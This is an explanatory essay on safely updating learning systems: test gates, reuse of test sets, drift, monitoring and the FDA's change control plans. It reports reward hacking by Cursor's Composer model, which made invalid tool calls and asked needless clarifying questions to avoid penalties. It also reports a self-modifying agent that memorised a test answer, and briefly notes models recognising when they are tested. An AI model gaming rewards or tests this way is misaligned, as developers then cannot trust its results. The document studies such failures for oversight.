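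The trial used all three fallbacks. The algorithm's server failed in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. Both times, their phones used the last schedule. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that few participants had any prompts scheduled, because another program had sent out blank schedules without waiting long enough for the algorithm's response. A further engineering fault made seven participants' data unusable.

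*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also describes MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use. On its first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list of participants did not change, and one person received the choice meant for another. The server later ran out of memory twice, and the team added an automatic warning during the trial. Monitoring did not find an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the permitted range in either trial. Most of the reported faults were in the software and communication around the algorithm, which a proof about the learning rule would not cover.

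An algorithm can also run correctly without learning anything. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, warn that its random choices can produce patterns that look like learning. They propose rerunning it many times on simulated people for whom suggestions make no difference, and checking whether similar patterns appear. The Oralytics team did this for 16 situations. The algorithm apparently learned that prompts help poor brushers in the evening when they have received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. Its estimate of their benefit also rose steadily for poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts, but the same happened in simulations where prompts had no effect.

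None of these trials guaranteed that each weekly or nightly update would be an improvement. That was tolerable because the algorithm could only choose whether to send a message, and the limits on its choices applied no matter how badly it learned.

### Commercial models that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, applies continuous learning to models with much more freedom. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its learning rule with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

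0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

This kind of training needs data from the version it is adjusting. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update, and one cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A long test before each release would slow the learning.

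In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that writes and edits whole programs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. It collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Before release, the new version must pass a set of tests without "significant regressions". When the company compared versions on randomly divided users, the updated model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

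The account gives no error rate for the release check and no margin for what counts as a significant regression. One release every five hours could mean about 1,750 a year, so even tiny permitted losses could add up. A strict statistical gate might still be practical. If Cursor divided a 5% error budget equally among a year's releases, each would need an e-value of about 35,000. The candidate in the earlier example, which wins three out of four disagreements, would need just under three times as many disagreements to reach that value as to reach 40.

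Composer found at least two ways to game its reward. Its developers originally discarded every example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. The developers then started counting these examples as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. The developers noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

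Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because users complain where a benchmark would record a higher score. That helps with faults users notice quickly. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, and a security hole in the code it writes might not be found for months.

Approving Composer's learning rule at the start would have meant approving a reward that encouraged broken requests. The developers found and fixed such faults because they were free to change the reward while the system was running. Each fix also created a new learning rule, and evidence about the old one does not show that the new one is safe.

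## Keeping the test results from shaping the changes

Cursor's developers could repair their model's reward because they saw how the model was doing. At a gate, however, seeing the test results is risky because anyone who sees them can adapt later candidates to the test. The test then no longer measures how well those candidates would do elsewhere. Clinical trials have long had a similar problem, called operational bias, in which people who learn the interim results act differently.

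### Operational bias in trials

If word spreads halfway through a heart drug trial that the drug is doing better than the placebo, doctors may stop referring their sickest patients, who would have an even chance of getting the placebo. Later participants would then be healthier than earlier ones. Participants who suspect they are taking the placebo may leave or get the drug elsewhere, and their doctors may prescribe more of other medicines to compensate. An investigator deciding whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack may lean towards the answer that fits the rumour. Most large drug trials hide who is receiving which treatment, but side effects often reveal it.

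A stricter alpha does not fix this, because alpha limits only errors due to chance. Suppose a drug is worthless and half of all patients improve with or without it. After a leak, doctors record an extra three in every hundred patients on the drug as improved. With 1,000 patients in each group and a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, the probability of a false positive is about 27%. With 4,000 in each group it rises to 77%, because a larger trial detects the doctors' bias more reliably. Lowering alpha to 0.5% in the larger trial still leaves it at 54%. A statistician could correct for a bias of known size, but nobody knows how much a rumour changed people's behaviour, or even in which direction.

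Trials therefore try to prevent the leak with a firewall. An independent data monitoring committee, whose members neither run the trial nor work for the sponsor, looks at the interim results. A separate statistician prepares its reports, and a written plan lists everyone who may see them. The committee tells the sponsor only whether to continue, stop or make one of the planned changes.

Even that answer reveals something about the interim results. Under a protocol where the trial grows by half only when the interim Z-score is between 1 and 2, anyone who sees the trial grow can infer that the score was in that range. Sponsors can limit this by keeping the exact thresholds in a document that only the committee and its statistician can read.

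### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when a firewall fails. The FDA wanted to know whether the obesity drug Contrave, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart, so the trial compared it with a placebo in 8,910 people at increased risk of heart disease. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues counted deaths from cardiovascular causes, non-fatal strokes and non-fatal heart attacks (*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, 2016). The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, after a first look at a quarter of the planned events had ruled out a doubling of the risk.

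At that first look, in November 2013, 59 people on the placebo and 35 on the drug had had an event. The hazard ratio (the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo) was 0.59, according to *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities* (2024). The trial's data access plan restricted these results to a core group, the law firm Goodwin notes. But Orexigen, the drug's developer, shared them with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, NEJM (2015) reported. The FDA responded by requiring a second trial.

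Orexigen had also used the results in a patent application. On 3 March 2015 they appeared in a public securities filing, and the company's shares rose 32%. Steven Nissen, who led the trial, said that releasing them was "strictly forbidden", according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). On 12 May the drug's developers announced that the steering committee had halted the trial. Nissen later told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop but saw no choice (*Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*).

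By half of the planned events, the early advantage had mostly disappeared. There had been 102 events on the placebo and 90 on the drug, a ratio of about 0.88. Since the first look, there had been 43 on the placebo and 55 on the drug. The first result, 59 events to 35, was never strong evidence of a benefit. Its Z-score was about 2.5, and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for four looks would have required about 4.

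Luck alone could explain the reversal, so nobody can tell from the counts how much the leak changed anyone's behaviour. MDedge reports that participants in both groups took their pills very irregularly, which a leak can encourage, but so can other things. The clearest damage was the loss of the remaining data. Cleveland Clinic (2016), which had directed the trial, called the drug's safety for the heart "inconclusive" because the analysis had only half of the planned events. Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty wrote in an editorial, quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, that approval based on interim safety data is "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement."

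### How candidates come to fit a reused test set

In software, test results can distort later candidates even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a developer tests many candidates on the same 400 tasks, and each candidate would succeed on exactly 80% of all possible tasks. Each score has a standard error of two percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of 10 will score 83.1% on average, the best of 50 will score 84.5%, and the best of 1,000 will score 86.5%. On new tasks, each of these winners will score about 80%.

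This kind of error grows slowly and is easy to correct if the developer knows how many candidates there were. It becomes much larger when each result influences the next candidate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that rank participants by their scores on a hidden test set. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a participant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. The best list will score about 52.6%. The participant then keeps the lists that scored above 50% and answers each question by a majority vote among them. The combined list will score about 61%, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

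Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect without any intention to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, set aside for testing. Each record had 10,000 variables and a label, all random noise. As a precaution, the analyst considered only variables that had a similar relation to the label in both sets, then chose the 500 most strongly related to it in the training data. The resulting classifier's true accuracy was 50%, but it scored more than 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used those records to choose the variables.

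Gao and colleagues produced the problem in a self-modifying agent by using the same 20 questions to suggest changes and to test them. After ten rounds with the simple gate, the average score on those questions had risen by 24.4 points. On 100 separate questions, the average had risen by 5.1 points after the first round and then fallen to 2.2 points below where it started.

One adopted change stored a test question about a Lady Gaga remix album in the agent's memory, together with the correct answer. The agent then got that question right. But a question about a South Korean band also contained the word "album", so the agent retrieved the Lady Gaga memory. As a result, it could read fewer articles and missed the one that showed who had formed the band. It still gave the right answer but cited the wrong evidence, and its score fell from 1 to 0.

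### Fresh data for every decision

The simplest remedy is to test each candidate on data that nobody had when the candidate was made. The error limits of the BAC and BABR policies depend on Feng and colleagues' assumption that every test uses newly collected data. After the decision, the proposer can see everything from the test, including the individual cases and their correct answers, and train on it.

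This approach requires a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to run 20 tests with a total error budget of 2.5%, each with a 90% chance of detecting a two-point gain. By Wu and colleagues' sample-size formula, each test needs about 84,000 paired tasks, or 1.7 million in total. A hospital that has to wait for patients' outcomes can't collect nearly that many.

### Revealing only the decision

A developer can reuse a test set safely by limiting what the proposer learns from it. Dwork and colleagues bound the effect of reuse by counting the possible sequences of answers. If the proposer has received k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ such sequences. For each one, the next candidate has some small probability of passing by luck, so reuse can multiply that probability by at most 2ᵏ.

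Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, build a gate on the same idea. The developer learns only whether the gate approved the candidate. The developer's choices form a tree that branches after each test, with one branch for "approved" and one for "rejected". For a series of 20 tests, the tree contains 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, possible tests. If their error probabilities add up to at most 2.5%, the developer has at most a 2.5% chance of any false adoption, whichever path the series follows.

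The required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number that divides the error budget, here a million. By the formula above, one set of about 163,000 paired tasks would be enough for all 20 tests, compared with 1.7 million if each test used fresh tasks. This calculation applies only if the proposer learns nothing else, such as the scores or the failed tasks.

Dividing the error allowance equally is too strict when the test set is small. The researchers therefore pass an approved candidate's allowance on to later tests. They also account for similarities between candidates, since similar candidates tend to be lucky on the same cases. In their most powerful version, the developer writes down in advance an exact procedure for producing hypothetical updates. The gate evaluates these updates privately, and the closer the real candidates stay to them, the less correction the gate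 needs.

The team tested the method by simulating a developer who was trying to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were unacceptable. A gate that tested each change at the 10% significance level approved at least one in 75% of the simulations. By the end, its approvals implied that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but the AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected gates kept the probability of any bad approval at 10%. Part of the 75% comes from running 50 tests without an error budget, so the figure does not measure only the effect of reusing the test set.

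In a second simulation, most changes were improvements, and the gates had 800 cases for up to 15 tests. On average, two changes were approved when the allowance was divided equally, 4.5 when it was passed on, and 5.5 in the version with a written plan. A drawback of all these versions is that the developer of a rejected candidate doesn't find out whether it narrowly failed or was far worse, or which cases it did badly on.

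### Revealing only new records

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% gets back "80%", and one that scores 81.4% gets back "81%". The announced score can rise only about 100 times however many submissions there are, so most submissions reveal very little. Random answer lists rarely beat the best score by the margin, so the majority-vote attack has few lists to combine.

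The Ladder's guarantee applies only to the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's theorem requires about 280,000 test cases to keep that score within five points of the truth over 100 submissions, with 95% confidence. About 1,700 would be enough if the developer fixed all 100 submissions beforehand. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Ten copies of an agent that each have their own Ladder and share the results would be like one participant with ten accounts.

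These figures cover the worst case, and people often overfit much less. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition on the contest website Kaggle. Participants had seen their ordinary scores, yet there was little overfitting, and the Ladder would have produced almost the same ranking. One explanation is that people who use a score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. An automated proposer that analyses every score would not be following that rule.

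### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout lets a proposer ask many questions about the test data, such as how accurate a candidate is or how strongly two variables are related. The method calculates each answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which the proposer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. With a threshold of four points, it would return 82% for a candidate that scores 82% on the training data and 80% on the holdout, but might return 81.6% for one that scores 95% and 81%. The threshold is also slightly random, and the method returns no more answers once the budget runs out.

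Because of the noise, changing any one record in the holdout barely affects how likely each answer is. This property is called differential privacy because statisticians first used it to protect the people in a data set. It lets the proposer learn about the whole population but hardly anything about individual records, so the proposer cannot fit a candidate to their peculiarities.

In the pure-noise experiment, the method prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the variables carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the proof requires far more data than the 10,000 holdout records in the experiment. For 100 questions, of which at most ten reveal a large difference, the theorem requires about 55 million records to keep every answer within five points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use and chose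 looser ones for their experiment. A developer who does the same has experimental support but loses the proof's guarantee.

### TRUST's correction for reused tasks

Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, draws up to 40 tasks from the same 200 in each round. If every round uses all 40, about two thirds of the tasks will have been used after five rounds, and 89% after ten. The gate requires better results from the next candidate instead of hiding the results of earlier rounds from the proposer.

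TRUST normally tolerates a loss of up to ten points. The correction reduces this tolerance in proportion to the chance that the next task has been used before, and a number called the correction strength sets the size of the reduction. When every task has been used before, a strength of 0.01 lowers the tolerance to eight points, 0.03 lowers it to four, and 0.05 removes it. Gao and colleagues compared these settings on questions from HotpotQA, with five runs each.

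| Correction strength | Final gain | Adoptions that were no improvement (standard error) | Largest drop during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.97 points | 23.33% (14.53) | 1.27 points |
| 0.01 | 11.58 points | 10.00% (10.00) | 0.02 points |
| 0.03 | 7.13 points | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.05 | 2.80 points | 0% | 0 points |

A stronger correction apparently prevented useless adoptions, but it also reduced the agent's progress considerably. With only five runs per setting, the fall from 23.33% to zero could be due to chance. At a correction strength of 0.05, the average gain equals its standard error, which suggests that only one of the five runs made any progress.

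TRUST's guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as the advantage that unacceptable candidates get from reused tasks. Nobody yet knows how to determine the right strength for the correction from the data. The right strength depends on what the proposer sees, since it can learn more from a list of failed questions than from a summary of common mistakes. A developer could measure the advantage of past candidates by comparing adopted versions on reused and fresh tasks, but the next proposer might exploit the test set more effectively.

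### Leaks through people and through optimisation

Some leaks in software testing closely resemble those in trials. A grader who knows which answers came from the new version may grade them more generously. A manager who hears that a candidate is ahead may announce it to investors, as Orexigen did, and then find it hard to reject. As in trials, graders should not know which version wrote an answer, and the people who hold the test set should not build the candidates. Otherwise, a tester might mention over lunch that the last version failed on children's X-rays, giving the developers information that the error calculations don't account for.

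A drug remains the same chemical whatever its developers learn about the trial, and they can publish everything once the trial is over because the next one will have new patients. A software proposer, however, can use each result to optimise the next candidate and may run thousands of tests overnight, so results remain a risk for as long as the test set is in use. The verification layer must therefore prevent candidates and their proposer from reading the test data as well as from altering it. Secrecy does not help with the separate problem of a model recognising that it is being tested.

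Unlike a trial committee, a program can run the test, apply the rule and delete the detailed results before anyone sees them. But a developer needs those details most of all to improve the system. A practical compromise is to keep two sets of tasks, one for development, with full results, and one for the gate, with only the decisions revealed. Once the developer has collected new tasks for the gate, the old ones can move to the development set, where the proposer can study every failure.

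## When the data or the users change

A fresh, secret test set shows how well a candidate does on the people or tasks the test set was drawn from. Those people or tasks may be different a year later, which statisticians call drift. The recalibration method for risk models needs no assumption about how patients change, but most of the other guarantees depend on the population staying much the same. Feng and colleagues prove the error limits of their BAC and BABR policies only for a stable population.

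### Drift that changes which version is better

Some drift affects every version of a model alike. If a hospital starts to admit sicker patients, all versions of its model may lose five points of accuracy, but the best version is still the best. A group sequential test then makes more errors than it should, because it treats all the data as coming from one unchanging population. Feng and colleagues instead suggest a combination test, which analyses each period separately.

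Drift does more damage when it changes the ranking of the versions. Suppose a candidate predicts complications better than the incumbent in winter and worse in summer. A test in January correctly shows that the candidate is better, but by July patients are worse off because it was adopted. It isn't clear whether adopting it was an error, since by December it will look like a good decision again.

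Feng and colleagues simulated both situations over 100 time points. Every version's sensitivity and specificity rose and fell in a regular cycle, and each candidate was worse on average than the current version. In one setting, the candidate and the current version rose and fell together, so the candidate was always worse. In the other, they were half a cycle apart, so the candidate was sometimes better.

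| Ranking of versions | Policy | Changes adopted, on average | Final sensitivity | Average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | BAC | 0.02 | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Constant | Never change | 0 | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Changing | BAC | 0.82 | 63.3% | 68.7% |
| Changing | Never change | 0 | 77.3% | 71.2% |

With changing rankings, BAC ended 14 points below a model that never changed. That gap exaggerates the harm, because the runs apparently ended when the original model was near the top of its cycle and its replacement near the bottom. Over the whole run, the loss was 2.5 points. Still, BAC had earlier prevented almost every bad adoption, and now it did worse than never updating, even though it averaged less than one adoption per run. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the rankings are reasonably constant before using either policy. A developer can check this by running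 old versions on each new period's data, although a ranking that has been stable for three years may still change in the fourth.

### Locked systems decay too

Never changing the model worked best in that simulation, but in practice changing it often works better, as it did at the hospital in Perth. Feng trained a model on records from an intensive care unit in Boston to predict which patients would die, and left it unchanged. Its average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years, even though random shifts in the records' dates, made to protect privacy, hid some of the drift. The average error of a model that predicted star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15.

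Drift weakens the case for keeping the current version when the evidence for a replacement is inconclusive. Wrongly rejecting a replacement only delays an improvement if the population is stable, but if the population is changing, the mistake also leaves users with a version that is getting worse. However, loosening the approval rule lets in updates that suit only the current season.

Feng's method, which can abstain from predicting at a fixed cost, learns how strict to be. It runs several approval strategies side by side. One always abstains, another adopts every update immediately, a third requires a statistical test, and others lie in between. All start with equal weight. After each period, the method multiplies each strategy's weight by

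e^(−λ · loss)

where the loss is the strategy's average loss in that period and λ is a learning rate. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. In Feng's simulations λ was about 1.6. At that rate, a strategy with a loss of 0.30 falls behind one with a loss of 0.10 by a factor of 0.73 per period, and after ten periods it has only 4% of the other's weight. The deployed system is a mixture of versions, weighted according to the strategies' decisions. The method excludes any version whose loss might be too far above the cost of abstaining, judging by recent data.

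The average loss stays limited because one of the strategies always abstains, and its loss is known. A standard theorem says that a method of this kind has an expected average loss of at most

(λδ + ln(m)/T) / (1 − e^(−λ))

where δ is the cost of abstaining, m the number of strategies and T the number of periods. With δ at 0.15, ten strategies and 50 periods, the best choice of λ is 0.70, which gives a limit of 0.30, or twice the cost of always abstaining. Feng achieves the same limit with a learning rate almost three times as high, so good updates come into use sooner. The price is the method's assumption that drift is limited.

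This guarantee no longer limits the number of bad adoptions. The system may use a harmful update for a while, as long as the average loss over the whole period stays below a limit. That limit can be generous, and in the simulations it was 60% above the loss from abstaining. The method also tracks only one measure and requires correct outcomes for a representative sample of patients in every period.

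Feng simulated a population that changed whenever a repeated statistical test approved an update, and the test did poorly. A version of Feng's method with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy in all four simulated settings. On the intensive care data, adopting every update without testing gave the lowest average loss, 0.075. Feng's method gradually put more weight on that strategy and had an average loss of about 0.08. Its caution raised the loss only slightly, and nobody could have known at the start that caution was unnecessary.

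### Predictions that change what they predict

The system itself causes some drift. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced.

Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts a higher risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% raises the default rate by a quarter of a point. The bank's first model predicts 70%, and 75% default. The retrained model predicts 75%, and 76.25% default. The next predicts 76.25%, and 76.56% default. The predictions approach 76.67%, where the model is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces returns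 the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far their distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two numbers depend on the loss function, with γ measuring how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, and retraining on those data gives models that differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. When εβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. In the loan example, each round cuts the remaining distance to a quarter of what it was.

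Above the limit, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be jammed. If it predicts a clear road, everybody takes that road and jams it. The retrained model then predicts a jam, so everybody avoids the road and it stays clear. Each retraining reverses the prediction, which is always wrong.

Each of these updates would pass a statistical gate. The data collected under the incumbent show a jam every day, so the candidate, which predicts a jam, is always right and the incumbent is always wrong. Once the candidate takes over, those data no longer support the update.

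The theorem requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, and a low enough sensitivity. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of these conditions fails. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem also needs a sensitivity below half the usual limit, and the amount of data required per round grows exponentially with the number of features. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles for a wider class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

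A model can be stable without having the lowest loss. At the stable point in the loan example, the model predicts a 76.7% risk, which matches the actual default rate, and its average squared error is 0.179. A model that predicted 90% would raise the default rate to 80% but lower the error to 0.170, because outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%. A gate that compared versions by their error on the outcomes each produced would therefore select the model that causes more defaults.

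Sengupta applies the same condition to SEA, which uses an assumed sensitivity to limit its adapter's steps and to widen the confidence bounds in its gate for harness edits.

### When treatment hides the outcome

In medicine, acting on a correct prediction often prevents the outcome that would have confirmed it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses TREWS, which warns of septic shock. TREWS estimates each patient's risk under standard care alone, but its warnings lead doctors to give antibiotics sooner.

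Suppose such a model predicts a 50% risk of shock for 200 patients and a 5% risk for another 800, and doctors treat 180 of the 200. If the treatment works, far fewer than the predicted 100 high-risk patients go into shock, and the model seems to overestimate risk. Evaluating it only on untreated patients distorts overall measures such as the AUC, because almost all of those patients are low-risk.

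Another method compares outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 20 untreated patients each have a predicted risk of 50%, about ten should go into shock. This comparison is fair if, among patients with the same prediction, a doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would fare untreated. But doctors usually have information the model lacks and may leave healthier-looking patients untreated, so that only 40% of the untreated group goes into shock. Monitoring can still work if this bias stays constant, because a rise from 40% to 50% would then indicate a real change in risk.

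The more doctors trust the model, the fewer untreated high-risk patients there are to check it on. If the true risk in that group rose from 50% to 70%, about 14 of the 20 untreated patients would go into shock instead of 10, but there would be about a 6% chance of seeing 14 or more even if the risk had not changed. In the researchers' simulations, a deterioration concentrated among high-risk patients took much longer to detect when doctors treated nearly everyone with a risk above 50%. Where it is ethical, one remedy is to withhold the model's recommendations from the doctors of some randomly chosen patients.

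### Subtracting drift from a guaranteed gain

If a developer can limit how much the tasks change, a gate's guarantee can allow for it. Cai and colleagues measure drift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of tasks. If 3% of an agent's tasks are replaced by others, the distance is at most 0.03. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's average can change by at most three points. With high probability, then,

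total improvement ≥ sum of the guaranteed gains − sum of the drift

Suppose an agent adopts five updates in a year, each with a guaranteed gain of three points. If task drift can lower its score by up to one point a month, the guaranteed gain for the year is 15 − 12 = 3 points. If drift can lower it by up to two points a month, the figure is 15 − 24 = −9, so the agent may have become worse even though all five adoptions were correct. Drift can lower the score even in months when the agent adopts nothing, so a strict gate that passes few updates soon leaves no guarantee of overall improvement.

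A difference between the test tasks and the real ones can distort the comparison between two versions by twice as much as it distorts either score, because it can raise the new version's score and lower the current one's. If it can shift each score by up to three points, a measured gain of five points might really be a loss of one.

The gate needs a limit on drift before the update is released. Developers can estimate past drift by sorting tasks into categories and comparing their frequencies, but this misses changes within a category, such as programming questions becoming harder. Part of the drift is also users' response to the update, and Cai and colleagues point out that data collected after the update comes too late to set this limit. Releasing the update to a few users first may not reveal the response either. For example, if 1% of drivers got the new navigation app, they could avoid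 the jam, but too few cars would leave the road to clear it.

### Monitoring an adopted version

No test before adoption can rule out later decay, so developers also need to monitor the version in use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas that compares a model's average loss since release with its loss on the original data. The method raises an alarm when an anytime-valid lower confidence limit for the average loss (one that remains valid however often it is checked) is too high. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise tests for an excessive drop in performance rather than for any shift in the data, since many shifts do no harm.

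*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses the betting game described earlier. Suppose a model had an error rate of 10% at release, the hospital will tolerate 12%, and the gambler starts with $1 and bets on errors. Her money grows by 66% with each error and shrinks by 9% with each correct answer. At an error rate of 12%, these gains and losses balance out on average, so an alarm set to go off when she reaches $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the rate stays at or below 12%. If the rate is 20% from the start, the alarm typically goes off after about 115 cases. If the rate is 15%, it takes about 750 cases even with the best stake.

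A model's average error rate since release responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and then rises to 20%, the average takes another 2,500 cases to reach 12%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues therefore use a CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control. The chart considers every date when the deterioration might have begun and uses the one with the strongest evidence. Checking so many dates produces more false alarms, so the researchers set the alarm threshold by alpha spending, with a total false alarm rate of 10% in their simulations. The method gave too many false alarms when it had too little reliable data from before the change.

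All these methods need the correct answers, which may arrive late. Feng, Emerson and Simon give the example of a blood test for cancer, for which the correct answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A developer who updated the test every month could adopt 30 new versions before the first version's results were complete. Other methods need few correct answers, or use a second model to estimate the first one's errors, but drift can make the second model inaccurate too. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that when a model adapts, its monitored scores can become dependent on one another, which violates an assumption behind some monitors.

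Retraining can also delay or prevent the alarms that monitoring would otherwise raise. In Feng, Gossmann and colleagues' simulations, retraining after a large shift only delayed the typical alarm, by 80 observations, because detecting the problem took less data than fixing it. After a small shift, retraining often repaired the model before any alarm, and fewer than half of the runs produced one. On real hospital data, a locked model for predicting the risk of nausea after surgery triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed accurate.

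### What rollback can restore

After an alarm, a developer can retrain the model, switch to a fallback or restore an earlier version. The self-modifying agent MOSS can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. This works well for crashes, which are obvious within minutes. But a slow loss of accuracy may take months to detect, and by then the old version may have become less accurate too. To prepare for this, a developer can run the old version in the background on current cases and measure its accuracy before having to rely on it.

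Rollback also doesn't restore the old population. If a faulty sepsis model leads doctors to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics for a year, the hospital can reinstall the old model in an afternoon, but the resistant bacteria that spread during that year will still be there. A bank can restore its old model just as quickly, but customers who defaulted because of the higher interest rate will still have the default on their credit records, and the old model will count it against them when they next apply. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is used. Under that assumption, restoring the old model would bring back the conditions in which it worked, which doesn't happen in either example.

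## Who sets the rules and enforces them

All the methods described so far depend on the developer keeping to the rule. A developer who sets the rule alone can also change it, for example by widening a margin after a promising candidate narrowly fails. Someone else therefore has to hold a copy of the rule and have the power to object, as the FDA does for medical devices in the United States.

### From the 2019 proposal to the statute

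In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrained its model every month might need twelve submissions a year. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer would describe both a "region of potential changes" around the original product and the procedure for making those changes safely. The agency had already tried this with some genetic sequencing tests, but it warned that it might need new legal powers to adopt the approach fully.

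Congress provided for predetermined change control plans in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a medical device manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that follows an authorised plan. The FDA published its recommendations for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued them in August 2025.

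The 2019 proposal was more permissive in one respect, because it might have let a device progress from spotting early signs of a disease to helping doctors make a definitive diagnosis. Under the statute, a planned change must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also generally wants the device to remain meant for the same patients and conditions, because it finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for other patients or conditions.

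### What a plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, supporting another brand of scanner, or improving results for a subgroup.
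- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the acceptance criteria beforehand and states which tests apply to which change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. The experiments with agents whose edits were safe alone and unsafe together show why that second step is necessary.

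The FDA will consider plans in which software installs its own updates without human review. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates may go. The plan must also state whether all copies of the device receive the same update or copies in different hospitals may develop differently.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan permits retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that passes can go into use without a new submission. If the manufacturer finds that a new model can also predict instability before it begins, it must make a new submission before adding that claim, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of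 ventilator software makes a change listed in its plan but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission.

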